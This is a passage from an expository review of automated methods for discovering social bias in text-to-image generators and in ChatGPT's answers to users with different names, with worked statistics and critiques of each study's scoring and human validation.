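The program divides this by the value it would have if one of the K scores were 1 and the rest were 0. With two counterfactuals, the result is the difference between the scores, here 0.49. Even if all 48 original doctors were men, the result would be only 0.76, because the stethoscopes make the original set resemble both counterfactual sets. It's therefore risky to compare results across prompts whose image sets have different amounts of content in common.

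Chinchure and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Across 11 occupations, the images from version 1.5 had an average CAS of 0.56 with the male counterfactuals and 0.44 with the female ones, compared with 0.52 and 0.48 for version 2.1. When they asked version 2.1 for "a philosopher", the strongest biases concerned culture, gender and facial expression, and most of the philosophers were Greek.

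They also checked GPT-3.5's suggestions against people's judgments. For each of 100 prompts, five online workers looked at ten axes, some from GPT-3.5 and the rest from a random sample of biases, and marked the ones that might affect the images. The workers accepted 90% of GPT-3.5's suggestions. GPT-3.5 had suggested 87% of the common social axes they marked, but only 54% of all the axes they marked. The workers could choose only from the ten axes they were shown, so the study could not uncover biases missing from the sample.

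In another study, people rated how biased the images were on a predefined set of social axes. Their ratings correlated with the MAD scores at 0.51. This is decent evidence that the score works for familiar biases, though it is only weak evidence for unfamiliar ones.

### From captions to a severity score

*OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a large set of photo captions instead of a single prompt. The language model LLaMA processes each caption separately and lists possible biases, each with a name, a set of classes and a question to ask about the images. It also marks any question the caption already answers, since a request for a female doctor should produce images of women.

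The program then merges candidates that share at least 75% of their classes and drops those with fewer than 30 captions, according to the supplement to *OpenBias*. The caption minimum removes noise, but it also removes any bias that concerns an unusual subject, much as the minimum cluster size in the Dutch audit could hide a small minority.

Next, the image generator draws several pictures for each caption, and LLaVA, a visual question-answering model, assigns each one to a class. The severity score measures how unevenly the images fall into the K classes:

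$$\text{severity} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log p_c}{\log K}$$

p is the share of images in class c. The top of the fraction is the entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread across classes, and the bottom is the highest entropy possible with K classes. Severity is 0 when every class has the same number of images and 1 when a single class has them all.

The instructions for LLaMA include "A picture of a doctor" as an example, with gender and age as its possible biases. Suppose that LLaMA adds coat colour and that the generator draws 20 doctors. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

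| Proposed bias | LLaVA's labels | Entropy / maximum | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 16 male, 4 female | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Age | 3 young, 12 middle-aged, 3 old, 2 unknown | 1.25 / 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Coat colour | 19 white, 1 blue, 0 green | 0.29 / 1.58 | 0.82 |

The program excludes the two doctors whose age LLaVA could not determine. White coats rank as by far the most severe bias, just as insects would have ranked first among the original WEAT results.

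The score also depends on how many classes the proposer model lists. If LLaMA had listed "non-binary" as a third gender and LLaVA had assigned no images to it, the severity of the gender bias would have risen from 0.28 to 0.54 for the same 20 images.

Chance can also make an unbiased generator look biased. A generator that was equally likely to draw a man or a woman would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 about 1.2% of the time. Among 300 candidate biases with two classes each, three or four would show such a split by chance. Requiring 30 captions makes this less likely, but it doesn't replace a significance test.

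When run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL, OpenBias found familiar biases of gender, race and age, along with a preference for yellow trains and Apple laptops. In a study with 55 people, participants' choice of the most common class matched the program's 67% of the time, which is not especially high for a task that mostly involves counting what appears in pictures.

The supplement also compares OpenBias's gender results for 36 professions with those of an earlier study, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for a single gender. The scores differed by 0.20 on average, which the team describes as high alignment. But doctors scored 0.23 in OpenBias and 0.78 in the earlier study, which on an even-split baseline means that about 62% and 89% of doctors, respectively, were of the same gender. Cooks scored 0.00 and 0.82. Different prompts may explain part of these gaps, but an auditor could reach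 opposite conclusions about doctors depending on which study she read.

Newer generators have replaced the ones in both studies, so the findings are now mostly of historical interest. But the idea of using a language model to propose biases spread quickly. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) extended it to explain how individual words in a prompt influence a bias.

### Searching for the prompts as well

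TIBET and OpenBias test only the prompts or captions that someone supplies. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for the prompts on which a generator is most biased, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates and alters them. Llama 3.1 writes 15 short prompts, and the program scores them and keeps the five most biased. Llama then writes two altered versions of each, for example by changing a doctor to a dentist. Five new random prompts bring the total back to 15, and the cycle repeats.

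To score a prompt, the program needs 15 images from the generator and 15 variations from Llama that fill in what the prompt leaves open, such as "A photo of a female doctor" or "A photo of a doctor in a clinic". CLIP, a model that gives texts and images comparable vectors, measures the similarity S between each variation i and each image j. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q\{\max_j S_{ij}\} + Q\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\right)}{\text{mean of all } S_{ij}}$$

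The program finds the best-matching image for each variation, and Q picks the fourth-lowest of those 15 similarities. This number is low when several variations have no good match among the images. The program then repeats this in the other direction, finding the best-matching variation for each image. A lower score means more bias. Unlike OpenBias, this method doesn't need a named bias or a set of classes.

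For "A photo of a doctor", the generator FLUX.1 Schnell drew no women among its 15 doctors, and the program listed the female doctor as a missing concept. Three versions of Stable Diffusion each drew at least one woman, so the program instead listed other missing concepts, such as an emergency room or a patient. This suggests a weakness in the score. It uses only the best match for each variation, so a generator that draws 14 men and one woman could score about as well as one that draws eight men and seven women.

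Cohen and colleagues ran 50 searches on each of the four generators. By their score, FLUX.1 Schnell was the most biased and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest Stable Diffusion version they tested, was the least. In these searches, FLUX always put a playing dog on grass and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always drew violets in close-up. When the researchers changed Llama's instructions to focus on gender, race and age, they also found a prompt for which FLUX drew only male scientists.

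To check the results, they showed people 15 images from a prompt the search had found and 15 from a random prompt, and asked which set looked less biased. They collected 30 answers for each of 40 comparisons, and the majority chose the random prompt's images in all but four. The difference in scores correlated with the votes at 0.71, though this is for the setting of Q that gave the highest correlation. The question covered any attribute the prompt left unspecified, so people were judging how repetitive the images were as much as how prejudiced.

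Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, took almost the opposite approach. They fixed the attributes in advance, namely gender, race and age, and searched for innocent-looking prompts that would skew them. The language model Mistral writes a prompt piece by piece, with instructions not to mention the attribute. At each step, simple classifiers use the generator's internal activations to estimate how likely the images are to show, say, men. The search looks for the prompt s that maximises

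$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log P(\text{male} \mid s)$$

The first term favours natural English, the second favours prompts that produce men, and λ sets the balance between them.

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other teams had modified to reduce bias, one by further training and one by adjusting the model as it generates images. The table shows the share of men in the images when the aim was to find prompts that produce men.

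| Source of prompts | Original model | Further training | Adjusted during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation prompts written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Mistral with neutral instructions | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Mistral told to skew towards men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Guided search, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The original model looks balanced on the prompts written by people only because the occupations it depicts as mostly male and mostly female cancel out. The version with further training is more balanced on those prompts but much less so on others, which is a good reason not to test a repaired model on the same kind of prompts used to repair it. The discovered prompts also seem useful for repairs. After additional training on them, the share of men in a similar search fell to 47%, compared with 71% after training on ordinary occupation prompts.

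The search adds less than the top and bottom rows suggest. In the model with further training, simply telling Mistral to skew the images worked almost as well, and the three-point difference is within the margin of error. On the newer Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, this instruction worked better than the search. On Flux, it produced 81% men, compared with at most 68% for the search. However, the researchers had to run a scaled-down version of the search on these two models.

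Some of the discovered prompts show how small changes in wording affect the gender of the people depicted. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Other prompts are less convincing because they hint at gender. Two that produced women describe an engineer in a red dress and a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being". A search that rewards any prompt that produces women will find hints like these, and a generator that follows them is doing what the user asked. Plitsis and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts that gave the gender away, but it evidently missed some.

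Pretrained classifiers that recognised only two genders labelled the images behind these percentages. Unlike MineTheGap, which needs only the generated images, the search needs access to the generator's internal activations, so an outside auditor could not use it on a commercial system that returns only images.

### A test with planted biases

None of these studies can measure what share of a generator's real biases its method finds, because nobody has a complete list of those biases. One solution is to plant known biases, as Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) did in *AutoDebias*. They trained 17 models to add an unrequested detail whenever a prompt contained certain trigger words. For example, prompts with "president" and "writing" produced bald men in red ties. Their detector, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, examines a few images and lists whatever appears suspiciously often.

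The detector found 91.6% of the planted biases when given ten images, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had planted the biases, and human annotators had selected images that clearly showed only the intended one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each method had named the right bias, and the detector was also a Gemini model.

The averages also cover different categories. OpenBias has no score for hairstyles, facial features or accessories, so its 31.1% is the average for the other two categories, headwear and "general biases". AutoDebias averaged 97% on those two, which is still far higher, but only two of the five categories can be compared fairly.

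It's also an unusual test of social bias, because only three of the 17 planted biases concern gender, race or age. The rest include mohawks, fedoras and Nike T-shirts. The planted details appeared in nearly 90% of images on average, which makes them easier to spot than most natural biases. To be selected for removal by AutoDebias, an attribute must appear at least 60 percentage points more often than expected. As written, this rule would ignore some extreme social biases. If half of all doctors are expected to be men, a generator that drew only men would exceed that expectation by just 50 points.

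### Separating social bias from dogs on grass

Most of what an open search finds has no social meaning. In MineTheGap's results, missing settings were the most common type of bias, followed by nature. On real photographs, OpenBias listed kite colour, pizza toppings and the age of elephants alongside people's gender and race. Someone who wants varied pictures of dogs may reasonably complain that the dogs are always on grass, but this doesn't disadvantage any social group.

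Chinchure and colleagues distinguish societal biases from incidental correlations. In their example, image generators tend to draw a computer programmer as a man, which is a societal bias, and with glasses, which is an incidental correlation. But they use the word "bias" for both, and TIBET scores both in the same way.

Keeping only the candidate biases about people, and discarding those about animals, objects and settings, would miss too many social biases. Suppose a generator usually draws women in kitchens and men in offices. A program would record this as a regularity in the setting, but it is a social bias because the setting depends on the person's gender.

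A better test is to change the social group in the prompt and see whether anything else in the image changes. If the grass behind the dogs stays the same whoever is walking them, an auditor can ignore it. TIBET's counterfactual prompts allow this comparison. The images of pharmacists in Asia and Africa had a higher ratio of men to women than the images for the neutral prompt, while those of pharmacists in Europe had a lower one. Someone still has to choose which groups to compare.

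### What the models themselves miss

A proposer model given only the prompt has no information about the images, so it can suggest only biases that are prominent in its training text. Sakurai and Sato (2025) used a language model this way in *FairT2I* to list sensitive attributes for a prompt, then added randomly chosen values of those attributes to the prompt to make the images more varied. They argued that nobody can write a suitable list for every prompt in advance, and that such a list may miss biases people do not recognise. Both points are fair, but they don't show that a language model will identify those biases.

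Cohen and colleagues describe a caption about a person holding a hot dog with onions, for which OpenBias proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, although the images showed no person. A language model can also miss patterns that do appear in the images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew most nurses in black and white, and FLUX often gave them masks, but a language model that had only the word "nurse" would be unlikely to suggest either.

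The OpenBias team tried to keep their own assumptions out by giving LLaMA examples that it had generated earlier. They write that this ensures "no human bias is injected", which is too strong, because LLaMA learned from text that people wrote. If that text rarely mentions caste, LLaMA will probably overlook caste, as Swinger and colleagues' American expert did. Separate experiments are needed to test how well language models know the stereotypes that particular communities face. AutoDebias avoids some of these problems by having a model examine the images, but its detector still missed 27% of the planted facial features, such as moustaches and blue eyes.

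The model that labels the images also makes errors. On images from Stable Diffusion XL, LLaVA agreed with FairFace, a classifier built for fairer predictions, on 93% of labels for gender, 72% for age and 56% for race. FairFace makes mistakes too, so we can't tell from these figures which model was right. But a ranking of generators by racial bias means little if two labelling models disagree about race in nearly half of the images.

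A study with people by Chinchure and colleagues suggested that their visual question-answering model was wrong 18% of the time. When they simulated errors at that rate, the CAS changed by only about 5% and the MAD by about 13%, because errors in different images partly cancelled out.

However, the simulation assumed that errors in different images were independent. If a labelling model tends to mislabel women in white coats as men, generating more images would not correct the error. The results would show a bias against female doctors even if the generator drew equal numbers of men and women. To detect this, people would have to label a sample of images and calculate the error rate separately for each group, since the rate for women could be much higher than the overall 18%.

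## Enumerating differences in ChatGPT's answers to different names

Most of the proposer models for image generators suggested biases before anyone had looked at an image. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, instead gave a language model pairs of ChatGPT's actual answers and asked it how they differed. The team included Adam Kalai, who had helped create the 2019 word-embedding algorithm.

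They studied "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier tests of language models concerned other people, such as job applicants whom a model ranks. To check whether those tests resemble ordinary use, the researchers mixed 18,900 prompts about decisions such as loan approvals with 18,900 random chat prompts, converted them all into vectors and ran k-means with two clusters. The clusters matched the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly (99.7%). A model's record on loan decisions is therefore a poor predictor of how it treats someone who wants help with a poem.

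### The same prompt under another name

ChatGPT can get a user's name from its Memory feature, which stores facts from earlier chats, or from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. When the study came out, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers could therefore take a real prompt and have the chatbot answer it again as if the user were called Ashley or Anthony. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something different next.

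The prompts came from paying ChatGPT users in late 2023 and early January 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled a sample of 10,000 by subject and task. People then chose nine broad domains, such as employment and travel, from the 20 most common subjects, and GPT-4o helped produce a list of 66 tasks within them, including "write a story" and "debug code". About 30% of 11.4 million further prompts fitted one of the tasks. The final collection had 1.1 million prompts, including up to 20,000 for each task and a separate random sample of 100,000 that covered all kinds of chat.

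For gender, the researchers used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names in US birth records since 1960. For race, they took 320 names from earlier research, 40 for each gender in each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). They compared Asian, Black and Hispanic names with white names of the same gender. The chatbot answered each prompt with two random names from each group, which gives four comparisons per prompt.

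GPT-4o also served as both proposer and grader model, so nobody had to read private chats. The researchers developed its instructions on two public collections of chatbot prompts and received only statistics and short descriptions from the private chats. They had GPT-4o remove the few prompts that stated or implied the user's gender or race, since these could conflict with the assigned name, as when a prompt from "a single mother" is paired with the name Anthony. However, this excludes the chats in which the chatbot has the clearest evidence of those traits.

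The first test compared the quality of answers given to different names. GPT-4o rated answers from GPT-4o mini, which was OpenAI's most widely used model at the time, on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. No difference between genders reached 0.1%, none between races exceeded 0.15%, and none was statistically significant.

### From seven prompts to a list of differences

Equally good answers can differ in style or content, and the Bias Enumeration Algorithm searches for such differences. In each round of its first step, brainstorming, GPT-4o receives seven random prompts, each with one answer to a female name and one to a male name. It lists the differences that occur more than once, describing each in at most six words. The instructions include gender and racial stereotypes among the kinds of difference to look for, but they label the answers "Model A" and "Model B" and don't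 identify the group each set was written for. Early versions produced descriptions too specific to apply to other chats, and the researchers found that showing several prompts at once encouraged more general ones.

GPT-4o then rewrites each description as a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?", and merges questions that mean the same thing. If the list is still too long, the program sorts the questions by length and truncates the list.

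In the third step, GPT-4o answers every remaining question for every pair of answers. It can choose the first answer, the second or neither. Like other language models, it tends to favour one position regardless of content, so the program asks each question twice with the answers swapped and uses the model's probabilities for each choice. If p is the probability in the original order and q the probability after the swap, the combined scores are

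$$r_A \propto \min(p_A, q_B), \quad r_B \propto \min(p_B, q_A), \quad r_C \propto \min(p_C, q_C)$$

where C means neither. Suppose GPT-4o gives whichever answer comes first a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally. All three minimums are then 0.05, so each choice gets a third and neither group gains. If it instead prefers the same text in both orders, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the minimum is 0.7 and the preference survives.

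Finally, the program tests whether each feature occurs more often for one group and keeps those that remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of questions. Eloundou and colleagues' outline of the algorithm also includes a later step that rates how harmful each remaining feature is, but the lists they published contain no harm ratings, so readers have to decide which differences matter.

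When brainstorming, GPT-4o can identify that chatbot answers vary in how simple they are, but it can't detect the bias until it labels thousands of pairs. Suppose the answers to women use simpler language in 52.1% of pairs and the answers to men do in the rest. In a random set of seven pairs, the women's answers would be simpler more often than the men's about 55% of the time, which is too close to chance to reveal the bias.

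This division of labour works for small differences that appear in many answers, but not for rare differences. If a difference affects one pair in 100, it will occur at least twice among seven random pairs in about one round in 500. A chatbot could therefore do real harm by occasionally steering women away from engineering, and GPT-4o might never list that pattern as a question to test. Running the algorithm separately for each task helps, because a pattern that is rare among all chats may be common in requests for career advice.

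The arrangement largely avoids circular testing, though, because 100 rounds of brainstorming would use at most 700 of the 100,000 prompts, too few to influence the test much. Swinger and colleagues countered circular testing with random rotations, and the Dutch auditors did so with sample splitting.

### What differed between the answers

The algorithm kept six features that were more common in GPT-4o mini's answers to female names and 14 that were more common in its answers to male names, across all kinds of chat. This table shows some of the differences in all chats and in particular tasks. A share of 50% means no difference, and a pair that GPT-4o called a tie counts as half for each side.

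| Chats | More common with | Feature | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | female names | simpler language | 52.1% |
| All | female names | more concise | 51.3% |
| All | female names | positive and encouraging | 50.3% |
| All | male names | additional aspects or context | 51.4% |
| All | male names | more specific examples | 51.3% |
| Write a story | female names | female pronouns for the main character | 52.7% |
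| Write a story | male names | slightly darker tone | 51.8% |
| Debug code | male names | more technical | 50.9% |
| Provide company information | male names | more formal tone | 52.7% |
| Recommend restaurants | female names | more emotive expressions | 52.5% |

(For features more common with male names, the original tables print the complement, such as 48.6%, and appear to attach it to the wrong group. The table above follows the study's definition of the statistic.)

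The racial differences were smaller. Answers to Asian names were more formal than answers to white names in 50.9% of comparisons and longer in 50.7%. Answers to Hispanic names were more structured in 50.8%. The algorithm found no significant differences between Black and white names in the published run.

None of the gender shares in the published lists exceeds 53.5%, but such small differences can be statistically significant when there are enough comparisons. Each comparison can be treated as a coin toss. With 100 tosses, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a share of 52.1%. With 100,000 tosses, the typical difference is 0.16 points, and 52.1% is about 13 times that far from an even split. If the algorithm tested 100 questions, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0005, and any share above about 50.6% would pass at this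 larger sample size.

A share of 50.3% can pass too, because ties reduce the random variation. If GPT-4o labeled 80% of the pairs as ties, for example, the typical error would fall to about 0.07 points.

Statistical significance therefore means only that the difference is unlikely to be zero. In 1,000 comparisons, a share of 52.1% means that GPT-4o chose the woman's answer as simpler 42 more times than the man's. No individual user could notice this. It might still matter across hundreds of millions of users if women regularly got slightly less technical help, but the study could not measure how the answers affected anyone.

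The number of features also overstates the number of separate differences. "Simpler language", "more concise" and "simplifies implementation details" all count separately, as do "more detailed" and "longer responses" on some of the lists for men. They may all reflect a single tendency to write a little less for women.

Some of the differences are also hard to object to. One of the larger ones was that recommendation letters used female pronouns more often for users with female names. People sometimes ask ChatGPT to draft a letter about themselves for someone else to sign, so the pronoun may be right. Stories that feature a female main character for users with female names are harder to judge, because a user could find the choice pleasant or see it as an unwanted assumption, and counting pronouns doesn't show which.

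### Scoring harmful stereotypes

Eloundou and colleagues measured harm with a separate score. One of their examples is a request for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving the education projects to Jessica and the engineering projects to William would repeat a familiar stereotype. But ChatGPT's answers vary at random, so it could give these answers even if the names had no influence.

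If both groups get education projects half the time, a quarter of pairs will match the stereotype by chance, with education for the woman and engineering for the man. Another quarter will reverse it. The score therefore subtracts the reverse rate from the forward rate:

$$h = \Pr(\text{stereotype}) - \Pr(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

Here that gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Suppose women get education projects with probability p and men with probability q, and the grader flags every mismatched pair. The forward rate is p(1 − q) and the reverse rate is q(1 − p), so the difference is p − q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the forward rate is 0.36, the reverse rate is 0.16 and the score is 0.20. The subtraction removes the random matches and leaves the effect of the name.

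Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o flagged reverse stereotypes in GPT-4o mini's answers about a tenth as often as stereotypes in the expected direction.

The researchers first told GPT-4o which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man, and it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, however trivial. When they swapped the labels, it often contradicted itself by calling the same two answers a harmful stereotype again. Rewording the prompt several times did not help.

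They solved the problem by hiding which group each answer was written for. GPT-4o now receives two unlabelled answers and chooses among three statements: that giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, that the reverse would be, or that neither would. It has to infer the direction of the stereotype from the text. If it reports a stereotype where none exists, it has no information about which direction matches the real names, so its errors should match them as often as they contradict them and cancel out in the subtraction.

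For the same reason, the program replaced the user's name with a placeholder wherever it occurred in an answer. It also analysed refusals separately. ChatGPT sometimes refused a request under one name and not another by chance, and GPT-4o tended to label this harmful. These cases would eventually cancel out, but if refusals occur in 1% of answers and harmful stereotypes in 0.1%, it takes a very large sample to detect the stereotypes.

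The placeholder did not hide pronouns. In one public example, a user asked for a short biography of someone who loves reading. The version for Kimberly refers to "her passion" and calls her "a cherished friend to fellow book lovers", while the version for James uses "he" and "his". GPT-4o rated the pair 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is a certain harmful stereotype, but people rated it 0.10. A rater can tell from the pronouns which answer is whose, so they may have caused the oversensitivity that hiding the labels was supposed to prevent. Such errors always point in the forward direction, so the subtraction can't remove them. They are most likely in tasks whose answers contain many pronouns, such as letters and stories.

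### How often stereotypes appeared

On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for every model. Writing stories produced the highest rate. The oldest model in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% on that task, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. An average over all chats would have hidden the higher rate for stories, which is a good reason to divide the prompts by task.

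Across the tasks, GPT-4o mini's rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions, although the tasks with high rates were largely the same. One possible reason for the difference is that the standard message introducing Custom Instructions states that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and instructs the model not to mention it unless it is relevant.

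Rates for race were lower than those for gender in every domain except travel, where ChatGPT tended slightly to match restaurants to the ethnicity of the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested Asian fusion cuisine to Quynh and an upscale American restaurant to Carole when each asked for a restaurant in San Francisco. The researchers also compared women's and men's names within each racial group and found that gender stereotypes were most common with white names and least common with Asian names. Comparing women with men without separating them by race would have missed this intersectional result.

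### Before and after reinforcement learning

A chatbot is first trained to predict text, then to follow instructions from examples. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that people or other judges prefer. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models just before reinforcement learning with the finished versions. The comparison used 18 tasks, chosen partly because they showed bias, and a random sample of chats.

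Stereotype rates fell in all of them. The finished models' rates were about a fifth of the unfinished models' rates, according to a line fitted through the results, and the reductions ranged from roughly threefold to twelvefold. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the unfinished GPT-4o mini told Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants and told Anthony that it concerned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

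The comparison is as much evidence that the score detects bias as that the training reduces it, because a score that could not distinguish those two versions would be of little use. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning itself caused the difference, since OpenAI may have taken other measures against bias in the same stage. The finished models also make fewer gross errors of every kind, and a correct answer is less likely to contain a stereotype.

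### Checking the grader against people

All these rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment, so the researchers compared it with human judgment in six experiments. Each experiment used about 50 pairs of answers to public prompts, chosen so that GPT-4o's ratings covered the whole range from −1 to 1. Forty people judged each pair for gender or race stereotypes and 50 judged each pair for a feature, without being told which answer belonged to which group. The 454 participants came from an online platform that recruited in 48 countries. In each gender or race experiment, half the participants came from each of the two groups being compared.

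The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human rating and how often the two agreed in direction. The last two columns give the same figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, Meta.

| What people judged | GPT-4o correlation | GPT-4o same direction | Llama correlation | Llama same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 | 87% |
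| Asian–white stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 | 68% |
| Black–white stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 | 46% |
| Hispanic–white stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 | 58% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% | not tested | not tested |
| More technical terminology | 0.67 | 76% | not tested | not tested |

The gender result is strong and held for both female and male participants. Of the gender examples the researchers printed, people gave the highest rating to a pair of jokes about expensive desires, one mentioning a designer handbag for Kimberly and the other a sports car for Robert. People rated the pair 0.78, and GPT-4o rated it 1.00.

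Agreement on race was much less consistent. For Hispanic and white names, GPT-4o and the participants disagreed about the direction more often than they agreed. Many of the human ratings were close to zero, where direction means little, but the correlation was also low, at 0.34. This experiment had only 43 pairs because GPT-4o had flagged few strong examples, so the estimate is imprecise. Eloundou and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT had fewer such biases or GPT-4o was worse at recognising them.

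"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" concludes that models from other companies did not agree with human raters substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic and white names, Llama's correlation with human ratings was twice as high as GPT-4o's. An auditor would do better to use human ratings to choose a grader for each comparison than to assume that the best grader for gender is the best for everything.

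Individual examples suggest why the ratings diverged. When asked which languages it could speak, the chatbot gave Rocio a list of a dozen, including Spanish, but told Jenna only English. GPT-4o rated this difference 0.97 as a stereotype about Hispanic people, while human raters gave it −0.20. When asked for a couplet, the chatbot wrote one about friendship for Meredith and one about bananas for Chiquita. GPT-4o rated this difference 0.98 as a stereotype about Black people, while human raters gave it 0.40. But Chiquita is also a well-known banana brand, which could explain the verse without reference to race.

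The sample also limits what even the gender result can establish. The researchers picked extreme pairs from a set of more than 100,000 because typical pairs contain no stereotype. A correlation of 0.86 on such a sample shows that GPT-4o can rank clear cases, but not how accurately it estimates a rate of one in 1,000 among ordinary answers, where a few systematic errors could account for much of that estimate.

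### Why the list of differences is a proof of concept

People checked only the two features in the table, although the algorithm produced dozens. Both came up often in the lists, and "simpler language" is the most prominent gender difference in the study. The correlation of 0.48 means GPT-4o's ratings explain only about 23% of the variation in people's average ratings.

GPT-4o's ratings were also far too confident. One user asked for the grammar mistake in "I are to finish this". One answer explained the error in three short sentences, and the other offered two corrected versions. GPT-4o rated the first as using simpler language with 100% certainty, while people leaned towards the second. GPT-4o and people disagreed almost completely about a pair of answers to a question about a concert date, which GPT-4o rated −0.99 and people rated 0.82.

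For this reason, Eloundou and colleagues describe the enumerated differences "more as a proof of concept than as definitive conclusions". They expect human ratings to be even closer to 50%.

Random labelling errors can't explain the differences, however. GPT-4o had no information about which answer had gone to a woman, so random errors would have affected both groups equally and pushed the shares towards 50%. The answers must differ in something that GPT-4o detects reliably, but it is uncertain what. If GPT-4o tends to label shorter answers as simpler, for instance, a small difference in length would appear on the list as a difference in simplicity. The algorithm's statistics are therefore more trustworthy than its descriptions, although readable descriptions were the main reason to use a language model.

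More human ratings could narrow this gap. Eloundou and colleagues suggest giving the grader worked examples or training it to predict people's ratings. They also point out that the grader isn't always wrong when it disagrees with people. When asked which of two lists of document software was more technical, GPT-4o chose the one with more specialised products, which most participants had probably not heard of.

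### Discovering differences between groups chosen in advance

In the ChatGPT study, people chose the genders, races and names, and the algorithm found only how the answers differed, whereas the 2019 algorithm formed its own groups of names. The ChatGPT study could not have detected differences in how ChatGPT answers older users or Muslims, because it made no comparisons by age or religion. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, notes that the study covers mainly English chats and common US names, and that information other than names probably affects the answers too.

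Names reveal little about some attributes, such as disability, so in a smaller experiment Eloundou and colleagues stated the attribute directly in the user's profile. They compared ChatGPT's answers when the profile said only "I live in Canada" with its answers when the profile added that the user was a woman, non-binary, Hindu, Jewish or Muslim, or had a hearing or visual impairment. Across 12 tasks, the profile of a woman produced by far the most harmful stereotypes, and the non-binary profile produced no significant bias. The two disability profiles produced little bias in most tasks but more in career advice, and the religious profiles produced more in stories.

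This experiment used the stereotype score, not the enumeration algorithm. An auditor could combine the two, since the algorithm needs only two sets of answers to the same prompts, but someone would still have to think of the profile.

Replaying a prompt under another name also holds everything else about the user constant. People from different groups write in different styles and ask about different things, and a chatbot may respond to those cues more strongly than to a name. Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users described as having limited English or less education. Their design would not detect such a difference, because Ashley and Anthony always send the same words.

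### From a search to a fixed test

OpenAI still uses the stereotype score, but in a much narrower form. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, describes a test with just over 600 prompts. In each conversation, the user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o still does the grading.

OpenAI chose the prompts because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. It describes them as ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, compared with 0.0093 and 0.0072 for two earlier models, but the differences were not statistically significant.

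Taken literally, 0.0101 is a net rate of about 1%, well above the 0.1% ceiling for random chats in 2024. The difference doesn't show that ChatGPT has become more biased, because the prompts and the way of giving the name differ, and dividing by ten is only a rough adjustment. The score is more useful for comparing models on the same prompts than for estimating how often users encounter a stereotype.

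Later in 2026, OpenAI ran the same test on its GPT-5.6 models. The bias sections of both reports give only this one score, for male and female names. They don't list differences in the answers or report results for race. A fixed set of prompts is easy to run and makes results easy to compare over time, but like any predetermined list, it can miss biases that aren't on it. The prompts represent the biases of GPT-4o mini, so a newer model could develop a different bias on other requests and still get a good score.

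Other researchers have adopted the idea of changing the user's name more readily than they have the enumeration algorithm. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) tests library questions from users with names from twelve demographic groups. The researchers wrote templates for the questions and also varied the type of user, such as an undergraduate student. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of open models for the same kind of service, cites the OpenAI study.

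*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) automates the search for prompts, whereas OpenAI's algorithm takes the prompts as given and searches for differences in the answers. Its program scores a chatbot's answers for bias, then alters the questions and moves into new subjects where bias seems more likely, such as parental care when the attribute is sex. The questions can either state the attribute or imply it with a first name. The program doesn't need millions of private chats, which few auditors outside a company like OpenAI could obtain. But a question invented to provoke bias may be one that hardly anyone asks.

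## Extracting associations from text that language models write freely

A typical benchmark item tests for one stereotype, such as that old people are forgetful. When a model writes a story about an old man, it fills in his job, his feelings and how he treats people, and any of these details can reflect a stereotype. Few of them look wrong in a single story. One story about a nervous woman in a hospital is unremarkable, but if women are nervous more often than men across hundreds of hospital stories, the model associates nervousness with women in that setting.

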